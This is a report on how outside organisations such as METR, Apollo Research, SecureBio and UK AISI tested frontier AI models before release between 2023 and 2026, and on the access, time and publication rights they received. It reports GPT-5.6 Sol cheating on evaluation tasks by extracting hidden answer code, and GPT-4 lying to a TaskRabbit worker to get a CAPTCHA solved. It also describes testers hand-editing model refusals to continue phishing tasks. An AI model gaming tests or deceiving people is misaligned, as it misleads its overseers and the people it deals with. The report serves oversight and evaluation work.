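# External Testing of Frontier AI Models Before Release: The Access, Time and Depth Testers Received, 2023 to 2026

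## What external testers need from a developer

External testing of an AI model is testing by an organisation other than the company that built it. It centres on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) limits the term to systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. External testers look for abilities that could contribute to large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or attacks on computer networks, and for behaviour the developer did not intend. They also try to defeat the developer's safeguards. Testing done before a model's public release is called pre-deployment testing, although the company's staff may already be using the model by then.

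An unreleased model is on the servers of its developer, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, so outsiders can test it only on terms the developer agrees to. Those terms determine how long the testers have, which version of the model they get, how much of its inner workings they can examine, what the company tells them and what they may publish. If the terms are poor, even testers with excellent methods may have little to report.

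### The testers

Three of the main testers are private organisations and two are government institutes, and they fund their work in quite different ways.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies AI agents, which are models connected to tools so that they can carry out tasks on a computer. It has mostly measured what agents can do, from small code edits to AI research. More recently it has looked at whether agents might act against human intentions and whether anyone would notice. Donations pay for nearly all of this work (the British government's institute is one of the donors), and a contract with the European AI Office brings in a small share. METR accepts no funding from AI companies and, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, no payment for evaluations. But it uses large amounts of free model access from the companies, which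 is worth real money, so it is not fully independent of them.

Apollo Research tests models for signs of scheming. Its *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI* defines scheming models as ones that "pursue their own goals while appearing aligned". Unlike METR, Apollo charges, because it thinks evaluation should grow into an established industry in which evaluators earn a fair wage. Under the policy in Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it generally asks a fair market price, refuses fees that depend on the result, and keeps anyone with a financial interest in a company off the evaluation of that company. A tester that depends on fees from the companies it tests still has a reason not to annoy them, and Brundage and colleagues, who include staff of both METR and Apollo, want people to explore other payment models urgently. In January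 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public mission in its charter. It raised money from investors and set up a product arm to build monitoring tools for AI agents. It wants to sell first to companies at the frontier of building or using agents, which may well overlap with the companies it evaluates.

SecureBio, which covers biology, published the Virology Capabilities Test with the Center for AI Safety. The test measures how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory work on viruses. According to *AIs are expert-level at many virology skills*, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own sub-fields. SecureBio wrote in 2026 that frontier models outscored every expert it had tested. Its income includes a multi-year grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, licences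 sold to AI companies and several grants from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026, *SecureBio AI*). The Forum also supported the virology test, according to its *Latest from the FMF*. The OpenAI Foundation has since granted $17.2 million to the SecureBio team that watches for new pathogens. SecureBio says that the grant can fund only that team's work and that its model evaluators have separate leadership and budgets.

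The government institutes are publicly funded. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British institute, UK AISI, describes tests for chemical and biological misuse, offensive cyber ability, effects on society, the capacity to act autonomously, and the strength of safeguards. UK AISI considers the science too young for an outside test to certify a model as safe, and says only that a test gives a snapshot of the model and a check on the company's claims. Its American counterpart, CAISI, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. CAISI has contracted SecureBio for biological work and has examined safeguards, for which OpenAI and Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of their safety classifiers (filters that screen prompts and answers) and details such as known vulnerabilities (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding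 External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*).

### Red-teaming and systematic evaluation

A developer who writes that "external experts" tested a model may mean either of two different things. One is expert red-teaming, in which a specialist, such as a virologist or a former police investigator, talks to the model and follows up on whatever looks worrying. At AISI, the expert either works through the fixed steps of a scenario, such as committing a specific crime, or starts from a broad goal like "make a lot of money" and sees how far the model can take it. The method examines a few areas in depth, and each scenario usually gets only one attempt. It can reveal a dangerous ability but not how often the ability appears, and a session that finds nothing is weak evidence that the ability is absent.

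Systematic evaluation needs a team and software. The team runs a set of tasks prepared in advance, scores every answer by the same rules, and compares the results with a baseline from people or earlier models. The graders are often language models, which the team calibrates against human experts. The scores can be reproduced in a later test, but AISI warns that automated tests do not mirror real use and should not be used alone to support strong claims. The institute therefore uses both approaches. It also runs some human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with AI help and with existing tools such as internet search. These studies are the slowest of all.

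### A test from start to finish

METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows most of the stages of a systematic test, and other evaluators' accounts cover the rest.

External testers first need a contract. Brundage and colleagues observe that testers usually get access to non-public information through custom agreements whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. METR (2026) signed a standard non-disclosure agreement for Sol. OpenAI's communications and legal team also had to review and approve the finished text, because OpenAI was sharing sensitive information.

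Testers and developers also have to arrange accounts and secrecy. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes giving each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and letting only the researchers on that evaluation generate or read its output. Those researchers work from a secret copy of METR's code. Staff may not confirm that METR lacks access to a model, because that could reveal by elimination which models it does have. Evaluators normally reach the model through an API, an interface that lets their software send prompts and collect answers. For Sol, OpenAI provided API access to the final checkpoint, to a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual safeguards) and to the raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. It also provided a guide to setting up Codex, its coding agent, and updated answers to a questionnaire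 about risk.

Before it starts to connect the model, AISI designs, reviews and approves its experiments and drafts the report of results, including the kind of headline claims it expects to make. It calls this preregistration. Launch is often close when access opens, so a team that only then begins designing its experiments will run out of time.

The first runs mostly check whether the evaluation works. A model can fail a task because the evaluator's software misreads its output or because the task has a bug. Testers have to find these faults and rerun the affected tasks before they can rely on the scores.

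Testers then try to draw out the model's full ability, which is called elicitation. AISI tries different prompts and settings, trains the model further on relevant examples, breaks safeguards, and builds scaffolding, which is software that lets the model use files or the internet or retry its own work. Tuning prompts on the same tasks used for scoring makes the score too high, so AISI keeps two separate sets of tasks. AISI says it still has a long way to go before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a well-motivated actor would.

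In the main runs, testers repeat the chosen set-up across the whole task set. METR ran Sol on tasks that yield a time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes, and 71 hours (with an interval from 13 to 11,400) if it dropped them. METR regarded none of these as a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion therefore depended partly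 on OpenAI's own results, which METR could use only because OpenAI provided them.

The developer's review and publication come last. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential material and leave conclusions about risk alone, and METR says that it changed no conclusion, takeaway or tone because of the review. Review does remove some detail. Lucas Sato of METR listed what was cut from an earlier public report on an OpenAI model: wording from an "assurance checklist", longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had sent to OpenAI on 1 August. He also said that none of the cuts affected the conclusions.

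### What a developer can grant or withhold

Charnock and colleagues divide access into the time an evaluator gets, access to the model, and information about the model. They define three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each of which combines a given amount of time, model access and information. The version of the model, which they treat as part of model access, and the right to publish also deserve their own categories.

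**Time.** AISI's light automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. Its standard tests, with manual elicitation and some red-teaming, take one to two weeks, and its most thorough tests take several weeks. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less can often find only obvious problems, because they cannot build new tests or repeat failed ones. Testers without enough time cannot conclude much from finding nothing, and they can also overstate a danger that a second run would have ruled out. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. Developers must supply staff for longer windows and may have to delay a launch, and the model can change during testing.

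**Version.** Training produces a series of checkpoints, or saved versions of the model, and testers may get a different one from the public. If they do, they cannot be sure that their results hold for the released product. AISI has considered doing most of its testing on earlier "proxy" models that resemble the final one, but says that how to define "similar enough" is an open question. Apollo Research argues that testing even the final checkpoint is too late to catch problems that arise during development, and wants evaluators to work inside the company.

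Evaluators also ask for a helpful-only model, a version trained to comply with all requests. Without it, they cannot tell whether a model is unable to help with a weapon or is refusing to. They need the ordinary version as well, to test whether its safeguards work.

**Model access.** The usual terms, black-box, grey-box and white-box, describe how much of a model's internals a tester can inspect and modify. The table follows the division in Charnock and colleagues.

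| Access | What a tester can do | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send prompts and read outputs; in better arrangements also read the raw chain of thought, switch off safety classifiers and use a helpful-only model | Abilities or hidden triggers that none of the tester's prompts happened to bring out |
| Grey-box | Read the probabilities the model gives to each possible next word-piece, and some internal signals; change how it picks words; train it further on the tester's own data | Changing the model's internal states directly, or training it towards an objective of the tester's own design |
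| White-box | Read and alter activations (the values computed inside the model as it works), read gradients (signals of how small internal changes would alter the output), and set a custom training objective | Facts about the model's making that are not in the model, such as the company's own test results |

A helpful-only model and a visible chain of thought count as black-box access here, since the tester still sees only text, but both matter a great deal. Without the chain of thought, a tester has trouble telling a true limit on the model's abilities from a refusal or an apparent underperformance. Grey-box access makes results more precise, because the tester can read a probability directly instead of estimating it from repeated samples. White-box access lets the tester search for abilities that ordinary prompting misses entirely, though the evidence for its value comes from openly downloadable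 models. Developers reasonably object that someone with the probabilities can work out parts of a model's secret design, and someone with activations and gradients can work out more. Charnock and colleagues answer that the company can keep the model on its own servers and offer the deeper tools through a controlled interface, or have the evaluators come on site.

A developer may be able to record every test question that passes through its servers, so AISI wants guarantees against logging to protect the integrity of its tests.

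**Information.** Charnock and colleagues sort information into training data, the configuration of the deployed product, the company's internal test results, and its safeguards. Without the internal results, evaluators cannot easily tell whether a low score reflects the model or their own weak elicitation. Without the system prompt, the standing instructions a deployed model receives, they may mistake the effect of an instruction for an inability. Some facts don't appear in a model's outputs, so testers have to learn them from the company. One is whether the company trained against the chain of thought, the model's written reasoning. Such training increases the pressure on a model to conceal its intentions there, which affects how far testers can trust the reasoning. METR counted it in OpenAI's favour that the company had refrained from this training. More access, time or information cannot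 fully make up for a lack of the others. A hidden trigger may be very hard to find from outside even for a tester who has the entire training dataset, and extensive documentation is of little use to a team with four days.

**Testers need the right to publish.** Without it, the public cannot tell a tester who found nothing from one who may not speak. METR had this right only in part when it evaluated Sol. It could freely publish anything based only on information that was public by then, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. Under these terms, confidential information that improves an evaluator's judgement also lets the developer block that judgement from being published. METR supports such arrangements as a way to work out how third-party testing should run, and thinks it reasonable for companies to check a report for trade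 secrets. But it told readers not to treat its evaluation as robust formal oversight that the public could rely on.

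## 2023: the plan for independent testing and the first trials

METR's terms for testing GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026 came from a private agreement with OpenAI. In 2023, researchers and governments had hoped for firmer arrangements, in which outside testing was a routine step before release and the results could change a company's plans. Their proposals and promises appeared between May and November 2023 in a research paper, a prime minister's speech, two rounds of company pledges, a presidential order and the statements of a summit. By then, one small team had already made a first attempt at outside testing, on OpenAI's GPT-4.

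### The researchers' proposal

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), published in May, set out the most detailed plan. Staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which would have to open up their models, helped to write it. It addressed harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Evaluators would test whether a model had abilities that could cause such harm, for instance in cyberattacks or weapons design, and whether it was inclined to use them harmfully.

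Under the paper's strict rule of thumb, developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues harmful aims of its own. A tester who finds such abilities therefore doesn't have to show that anyone is likely to use them. Before releasing such a model, the developer needs very strong controls against misuse and very strong evidence that the model will behave as intended.

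Shevlane and colleagues wanted evaluations from three sources. Developers would evaluate their own models. They considered these internal evaluations irreplaceable because a company's staff know the model's design and can examine it more deeply than anyone working through an API. Outside researchers would get access, "likely via an API", to explore the model or test it for particular properties. Independent auditors would evaluate the model to judge, or help judge, whether the company could safely release it or train a new one.

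The results would "inform (or bind)" decisions about training, release and security. If the results only inform decisions, a company can still launch a model after a worrying report. For the near term, Shevlane and colleagues mostly described this weaker arrangement, in which worrying results should lead a company to delay or pause training, and could lead to a recommendation against release or to a more restricted launch. They thought that in "mature governance regimes" a risky training run might need approval from an outside auditor or a regulator. They also suggested that policymakers make external audits mandatory for highly capable models and write into regulation that companies should not deploy models that pose extreme risks.

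They were less definite about time. They wrote that industry standards or regulation "could require a minimum duration" for evaluation before release, including the time outsiders have access, but did not say how long it should be.

Shevlane and colleagues wanted evaluations to be thorough but asked for rather little access for outside testers. They said evaluations should bring out hidden abilities through prompting or fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). Evaluations should also cover the model at several points in its development, since results from the end of a long process may reveal little about the base model. Eventually, they should examine how a model arrives at its behaviour and rule out that it is behaving well only to pass. That last step would require white-box access, which the paper did not ask developers to give outsiders.

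They also described how testing could go wrong. Users had worked with the language model GPT-3 for many months before researchers found that asking it to reason step by step made it much more capable, so a test can miss an ability the model already has. A company might also train its model, by accident or on purpose, to pass the tests, as Volkswagen had done with its cars' emissions tests. To guard against this, they proposed that developers and auditors keep some tests private. Sharing results before release could tip off competitors, who might then rush their own launches. Companies might also trust the results too much and release a risky model.

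Two months later *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) proposed a similar safety standard, a thorough risk assessment covering the dangerous capabilities a model has or could have and how controllable it is. It described testing for dangerous capabilities at the time as largely defining an unwanted behaviour and trying to provoke it with red-teaming and other improvised techniques. Evaluations were therefore much less developed than they needed to be for the proposals to make release depend on them.

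### What companies and governments promised

The first government announcement came from Britain on 12 June 2023. In his *PM London Tech Week speech*, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak (2023) said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". The access was meant to help build better evaluations and improve understanding of the models' opportunities and risks. Sunak did not describe it as a check that a model had to pass.

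The promise of "early or priority access" allowed the companies to keep their word without showing anyone an unreleased model, since "priority" access could mean letting a government team use a model already on sale more heavily than other customers. Sunak did not mention versions, internal access or a number of days. A week later The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) reported that it was still unclear what the companies had pledged to share. The speech was more concrete about funding, with £100 million for an expert taskforce, which gave Britain a team that could do the testing.

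In July the Biden administration published pledges by seven American companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. In *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies committed to "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems" for misuse, societal risks and national security concerns. They promised to develop a detailed testing regime that drew on "independent domain experts" for all major public releases within scope. The regime was to give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyber capabilities, tool use, bias, and a model's capacity to copy itself.

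These commitments were voluntary. The companies said that they intended to keep them until regulation covered substantially the same issues, and the White House called them only a first step towards binding obligations. The wording also left a good deal to the companies:

- The commitments about particular models covered only those more powerful than the industry frontier, with GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 given as examples of what a new model had to exceed. A company that merely caught up with GPT-4 had promised nothing about testing that model.
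- The announcement was clearer about timing than the commitment. It spoke of testing AI systems "before their release", as CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, reported. The commitment itself had red-teaming "for" major releases, although the introduction described a duty to make products safe before the public gets them.
- The companies would publish the safety evaluations they had carried out, including those for dangerous capabilities where publication was responsible. They made no promise that outside testers could publish anything themselves.
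- In a separate commitment on security, the companies agreed to limit access to unreleased model weights to people whose jobs required it. A company could count a contracted tester among those people, but the pledge gave it a good reason not to.

The commitments set no minimum period of access and no rule for what should happen after a bad result. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), an Associated Press story, noted that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

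Eight more companies signed in September. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) has nearly the same wording on red-teaming as the July text, but covers models more powerful than the signatory's own most advanced one. That suited companies behind the leaders, because most of their next models would probably have fallen outside the July definition. The White House's announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), called the commitments "an important bridge to government action" and said that an executive order was on the way.

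President Biden signed that order, Executive Order 14110, on 30 October. Unlike the pledges, it created a legal duty. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. He directed the Commerce Department to require companies developing the most powerful models to report on their training runs, how they protected the models and their weights, and the results of their red-team tests. Until the department set its own definition, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which was above most outside estimates for GPT-4.

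The order did not require companies to let outsiders test their models. A developer could comply fully by running every test itself and reporting the results. The reporting requirement also did not let the government block a model's release based on those reports. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Days after Biden signed his executive order on AI, Sunak hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, on 1 and 2 November. In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries (including the United States and China) and the European Union agreed that developers of frontier AI have a particularly strong responsibility for safety, including through testing and evaluation. The declaration created no legal duty.

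On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies discussed testing by states. The British chair's statement recorded support for a government role in testing frontier models before and after release, especially for risks to national security and society. Sunak presented this as an agreement to test new models before release, but the statement was a summary of a discussion, which is weaker than a signed commitment. It set no minimum access, no testing window and no consequence for a company that refused. By 2024, observers were disputing whether the companies had promised pre-release access at all.

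Britain also used the summit to launch the AI Safety Institute, which grew out of Sunak's taskforce. The government asked it to evaluate advanced models and said it was not a regulator. It had no legal right to demand a model, so its access depended on the companies' consent. The United States announced its own institute, the forerunner of CAISI, the same week.

### The test of GPT-4

The GPT-4 trial came before all of these texts. OpenAI finished training the model in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. Between those dates, it gave early access to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose evaluation team, ARC Evals, later became METR.

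ARC tested whether GPT-4 could gather resources and copy itself without human help. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the testers connected the model to a simple program that let it run code, reason step by step and hand parts of a job to copies of itself. They then examined whether this program, running on a cloud service with a small amount of money and an account for a language model API, could make more money, set up more copies of itself and make itself harder to stop. The individual tasks included carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server, and hiding traces on the server the program was using.

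In one exchange from these tests that became famous, the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. Prompted to reason out loud, the model reasoned that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse, then told the worker it had a vision impairment. The exchange is evidence that GPT-4 could produce a useful lie in the middle of a task. It is much weaker evidence about autonomy, because it was one step of a longer job, and ARC Evals later explained that early versions of its method had let people step in and fix small things.

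ARC found the versions it tested "ineffective" at autonomous replication, on the basis of preliminary experiments. OpenAI's own summary was that the model was "probably not yet capable" of it. The system card also gives the conditions under which ARC had reached this result:

- ARC had several early versions of GPT-4 but not the final one. The released model had a longer context (it could take in more text at once) and in some cases solved problems better, and both improvements bore on what had held the earlier versions back.
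- ARC could not fine-tune the model, although fine-tuning it for the task could have changed the outcome.

OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could make "a reliable judgement" of these abilities in the released model. OpenAI released the model without waiting for either, so it cannot have treated a reliable answer from ARC as a condition of the launch, though the test may well have reassured the company. This account of ARC's work is OpenAI's, and the card does not give the length of ARC's access.

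OpenAI counted ARC's work as part of a much larger and longer programme of expert red-teaming. It began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, about seven months before launch, and engaged more than 50 people from fields such as chemistry, nuclear risk, cybersecurity, disinformation, law and healthcare. They worked in rounds, testing an early version and then testing again after OpenAI added safeguards. The seven months are the length of the whole programme, and how long each expert worked with the model is not on record.

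Security specialists found that GPT-4 could explain some vulnerabilities when the source code was short enough, but was poor at building working attacks from them. A chemist connected GPT-4 to a literature search, a molecule database and a purchasing tool, used the combined system to find compounds similar to a leukaemia drug that were available to buy, and ordered one. The supplier required a university or laboratory address, but the package arrived at the chemist's home, and OpenAI could not explain why.

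OpenAI used these findings to direct its safety work, trained the model to refuse more kinds of request and reported that it had reduced the risk in many of the areas the experts had identified. The findings therefore had some influence on the released model, but OpenAI decided what to fix and when it had fixed enough. It also acknowledged that the testing was not comprehensive and that its choice of experts, mostly highly educated and with ties to English-speaking Western countries, had introduced biases.

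The red-teamers had early versions and precursors of the launch model. OpenAI describes its adversarial testing of the launch version on 10 March, four days before release, as internal. On OpenAI's account, then, neither ARC nor the 50 experts had the exact model that was released to the public.

### The repeat on GPT-4 and Claude

Later in 2023 the ARC Evals team published its method, with results that allow a rough check on how much the difference between versions of GPT-4 mattered. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) built four agents. Two ran on the released GPT-4, one with simpler software around it and the other with more complex software. The third used the complex software with the pre-release GPT-4 that OpenAI had given to red-teamers, and the fourth ran on Anthropic's Claude v1.3.

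The testers were measuring what they called autonomous replication and adaptation, which is an AI system's ability to make money, use it to get more computing power, install and improve itself on new machines, and change its approach when a plan fails. They did not require that the system be able to break out of its developer's control, because they wanted the test to remain useful if someone stole the model.

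The test had 12 tasks. The easiest was to find a password in a set of files, and one of the hardest was to carry out a complete phishing attack on a student volunteer. Kinniment and colleagues deliberately chose tasks easier than real replication. They were fairly confident that an agent able to replicate in the real world would solve most or all of the 12, so an agent that failed many of them was probably far from that point. All four agents solved only the easiest. In the phishing run, the agent researched someone else with the target's name and based its personalised email on that person.

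Claude and GPT-4 often refused parts of this work because their developers had trained them to refuse unethical requests. The testers wanted to measure ability, so they edited the refusals by hand, for instance replacing a statement that the model could not do the task with one that it would make a plan. The model then usually continued. In the phishing run they made ten such edits, affecting about 6% of the agent's actions. They would not have needed to do this with a helpful-only model, which is not trained to refuse such requests.

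The released GPT-4 completed three more tasks than the pre-release version, according to the team's summary, *ARC Evals new report*. OpenAI's further training before launch, meant to make the model more helpful and less harmful, had apparently also made it a better agent. The comparison is small, since each agent tried each task once. Still, like OpenAI's own caveat, it suggests that outsiders had tested a weaker agent than the public could build on launch day.

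A reader of the summary disputed what the failures showed about the models. The reader said the team had tested whether its own agents reliably did each task, when the important question was whether any agent could, given a reasonable number of tries and some help. The reader had ChatGPT write a script that counted the dogs in a picture, a task none of the four agents had completed, and argued that a moderately technical person could get publicly available models to do nearly all the others. A member of the team replied that the report was meant to set out a method, that better agents were almost certainly possible, and that solving pieces of a task is often very different from completing the whole task without help.

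The reply seems right about the difference, but the objection also stands, and Kinniment and colleagues had largely conceded it. They wrote that their results "do not upper-bound the risk from a particular model", because better software or further training could produce a more capable agent from the same model. They also said the tests gave no good assurance about the next generation, such as a model trained with 100 times the effective computing power, unless evaluators ran further tests during that model's training. Access in the last weeks before a launch would come too late for those tests.

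Less is public about the early tests of Anthropic's models. Shevlane and colleagues wrote that ARC Evals had run its self-replication evaluation on both Claude and GPT-4 before their wider release. The later report has results for Claude v1.3 and the early GPT-4, but describes only the early GPT-4 as a pre-release version. Anthropic has said that the collaboration required significant science and engineering support on its side. A company with no obligation to test could decide not to provide that support again.

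### The expectations of 2023

The proposals, promises and first trials set up five expectations for comparison with later testing. Only some had a commitment behind them, and none was legally binding.

1. Early access. Outsiders would see a model before the public did, and preferably during training. Three companies promised Britain "early or priority" access, and the White House pledges supported testing before release, all voluntarily.
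2. Enough time. Shevlane and colleagues suggested a required minimum. No government or company text of 2023 set a number of days.
3. Deep access. Testers would have the final model and the means to bring out its full ability, including fine-tuning. ARC had neither for GPT-4, and no government secured a promise of them.
4. Independence. Experts or auditors from outside the company would do part of the testing. The companies accepted this in principle but did not settle who would choose the testers, pay them or let them publish.
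5. Power to affect release. A worrying result would delay, restrict or stop a launch. Researchers proposed this, and the decision remained with the developers.

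## Late 2023 to summer 2024: what the promises of access produced

After the Bletchley summit, British ministers told the public and Parliament that the companies had agreed to give access to their new models. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), Sunak called the outcome a "landmark agreement" and welcomed the companies' willingness to deepen the "privileged access" Britain already had. A week later a junior minister, Paul Scully, stated more definitely in *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (UK Parliament, 2023), a written statement, that the companies had agreed to support independent testing of the next iteration of their models. He added that Britain welcomed their commitments to let the new AI Safety Institute test frontier models before deployment.

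The chair's statement on the summit's testing session, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), has no such commitment. The governments accepted a growing role in seeing that models "developed within their countries" received outside evaluations. Most of the leading developers were American, so this wording gave the British institute little claim on their models.

### The Gemini tests

Google DeepMind let outsiders test two models before deployment. The first was Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Google's most capable model at the turn of 2024. According to AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman's blog on the safety practices of AI companies, Google shared the model with outside groups it did not name, apparently including UK AISI, to test for dangerous capabilities. The testers received it with its safety training and safety filters in place and could not fine-tune it.

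Stein-Perlman argued that evaluators should get somewhat deeper access than users will, so that if evaluators fail to bring out a dangerous ability, users would probably fail too. He thought evaluators needed even deeper access to assess the risk of stolen weights, because a thief could remove every safeguard and train the model further. The Gemini 1.0 Ultra testers had roughly the access an ordinary customer would get, only earlier.

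Testers of Gemini 1.5 Pro had better terms. Google wrote in its technical report that they had black-box access to a February 2024 checkpoint for "a number of weeks", through a chat window and an API, and could turn the safety filters down or off. The model kept its safety training, and Google again did not allow fine-tuning.

Google picked the outside groups for their knowledge of societal, cyber, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and paid them. They came from universities, civil society and companies, designed their own methods, and regularly presented their work to Google's staff. Some tested full-time and others for one to three days a week, so "a number of weeks" may have meant only a few working days for some groups. Google published high-level results.

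Very few testing durations have been published for this period. The blogger miclchen's compilation *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, made with the help of a language model, lists only two models launched between the Bletchley summit and the end of August 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4o. GPT-4o launched on 13 May 2024, and its red-teamers had worked with snapshots of the model since early March. That suggests the programme as a whole had about two and a half months before launch, but OpenAI did not state how long any one tester had.

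### The survey and the Politico report

In May 2024 Stein-Perlman surveyed what the companies had publicly disclosed about outside evaluations before deployment. He looked for systematic evaluations, whose test suites he estimated take about 10,000 hours to develop, and excluded expert red-teaming, which he estimated takes about ten hours per specialist. He found one recent case, in which Google DeepMind had shared Gemini with UK AISI, and he called that sharing minimal.

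Many people in AI safety believed that METR had a standing arrangement to see new models. Stein-Perlman wrote that this was incorrect. METR had evaluated GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 in the first half of 2023, and he found no sign of special access since then. The companies' written policies promised little more:

- Anthropic mentioned "external audits" in its Responsible Scaling Policy only among early thoughts about a future, more dangerous class of model.
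- OpenAI had written in February 2023 that it was important to submit to independent audits before releasing new systems, and promised more detail later that year. Stein-Perlman did not believe that it ever gave any. Its Preparedness Framework provided for third parties to audit its own evaluations, and had nothing about outsiders running theirs before a launch.
- Google DeepMind promised in its Frontier Safety Framework to "explore" how to involve independent third parties.
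- Meta reported outside red-teaming for chemical, biological and similar risks, and Microsoft was still building up its capacity for red-teaming.

His method could not detect a test that both sides kept secret, and it could miss public ones too. His first version left out the Gemini 1.5 Pro testing, which he added after Mary Phuong pointed out the mistake. The survey is good evidence that the companies had disclosed little, but weaker evidence that they had shared little.

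The British government did not disclose which models it was testing. On 17 April 2024 Greg Clark, chair of the Commons science committee, asked the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, whether the institute had seen the models that developers were about to release, and whether developers had made the changes it requested. Donelan replied, according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2024), that the institute was testing models before and after deployment, but that she could not name them because the information was "highly commercially sensitive". She said she expected developers to act on any risks found, but did not say whether any had.

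Later that month Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given the institute a model before release. OpenAI and Meta were about to launch new models without giving it access, according to four people close to the matter, and Anthropic had released Claude 3 in March without a British test. In May the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, cited such reports in *Safety first?* as a sign that voluntary agreements were weakening. It added that testers with access could usually only prompt the model through an API and could not examine its training data.

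Many readers took Politico's report to mean that the companies had broken a promise. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, wrote in its newsletter that companies should not be trusted to keep safety commitments that conflict with their business interests. When readers asked where the companies had made this commitment, a writer of the newsletter found Sunak's speech, a press release and news coverage. The writer concluded that there had probably been a verbal agreement, and that the companies had violated its spirit but had not broken a written promise. A reader then suggested that the "agreement" was only the Bletchley session on testing. The writer accepted that this was possible, and that the companies would then have violated nothing. Stein-Perlman also suspected that the reports of a commitment came from that session, though he was puzzled that the companies had not cleared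 the matter up.

Politico's claim about Google DeepMind is harder to check. One participant in an online discussion had heard privately, from people at the institute and at either OpenAI or Anthropic, that other developers were sharing models too. No named source backed that claim, and the government would not confirm or deny it.

In *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), published on 28 May, Clark's House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee warned that a lack of access, if the reports were true, would undermine the institute's mission. It asked the government to disclose which models the institute had tested before deployment, what it found, and whether developers had made or refused changes. It also asked the government to name any developer that had refused access and give the reason. In January 2026, when a member asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI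 and Meta had provided access, a minister still declined to give a "running commentary" on the models under test, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

UK AISI did publish some results in May 2024. Its *Fourth progress report* announced tests of publicly available models in cyber, chemical and biological risks, safeguards and autonomy. It also announced a technical team of more than 30 researchers. According to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*, the institute would not name the models or their developers. The institute had a team able to test models, but its published results could not show whether companies were giving that team access before launch.

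### The companies' explanations

Meta's objection was about jurisdiction. Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs, told Politico that companies could not jump through hoops in every country, and that Meta's "principal relationship" was with the US institute. The Bletchley text partly supports him, since it gave each government the models developed in its own country. But the US institute was a few months old and had announced no testing agreement with any company. On 2 April the UK government (2024) had also announced a partnership with the United States to share information about the capabilities and risks of AI models, so a British test could have served both governments. When the US institute announced its first agreements in August, Meta was not among the signatories.

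Other company sources worried that testing could leak trade secrets or delay releases. The worry about leaks is reasonable, because even an honest tester learns a model's features and likely release date, and may come away with embarrassing examples of its behaviour. Evaluators can reduce this risk but cannot remove it. AISI later described using codenames for companies and for each testing exercise, and limiting sensitive material to named groups of staff. Whether testing delays a release depends on how early the company grants access, which is largely up to the company.

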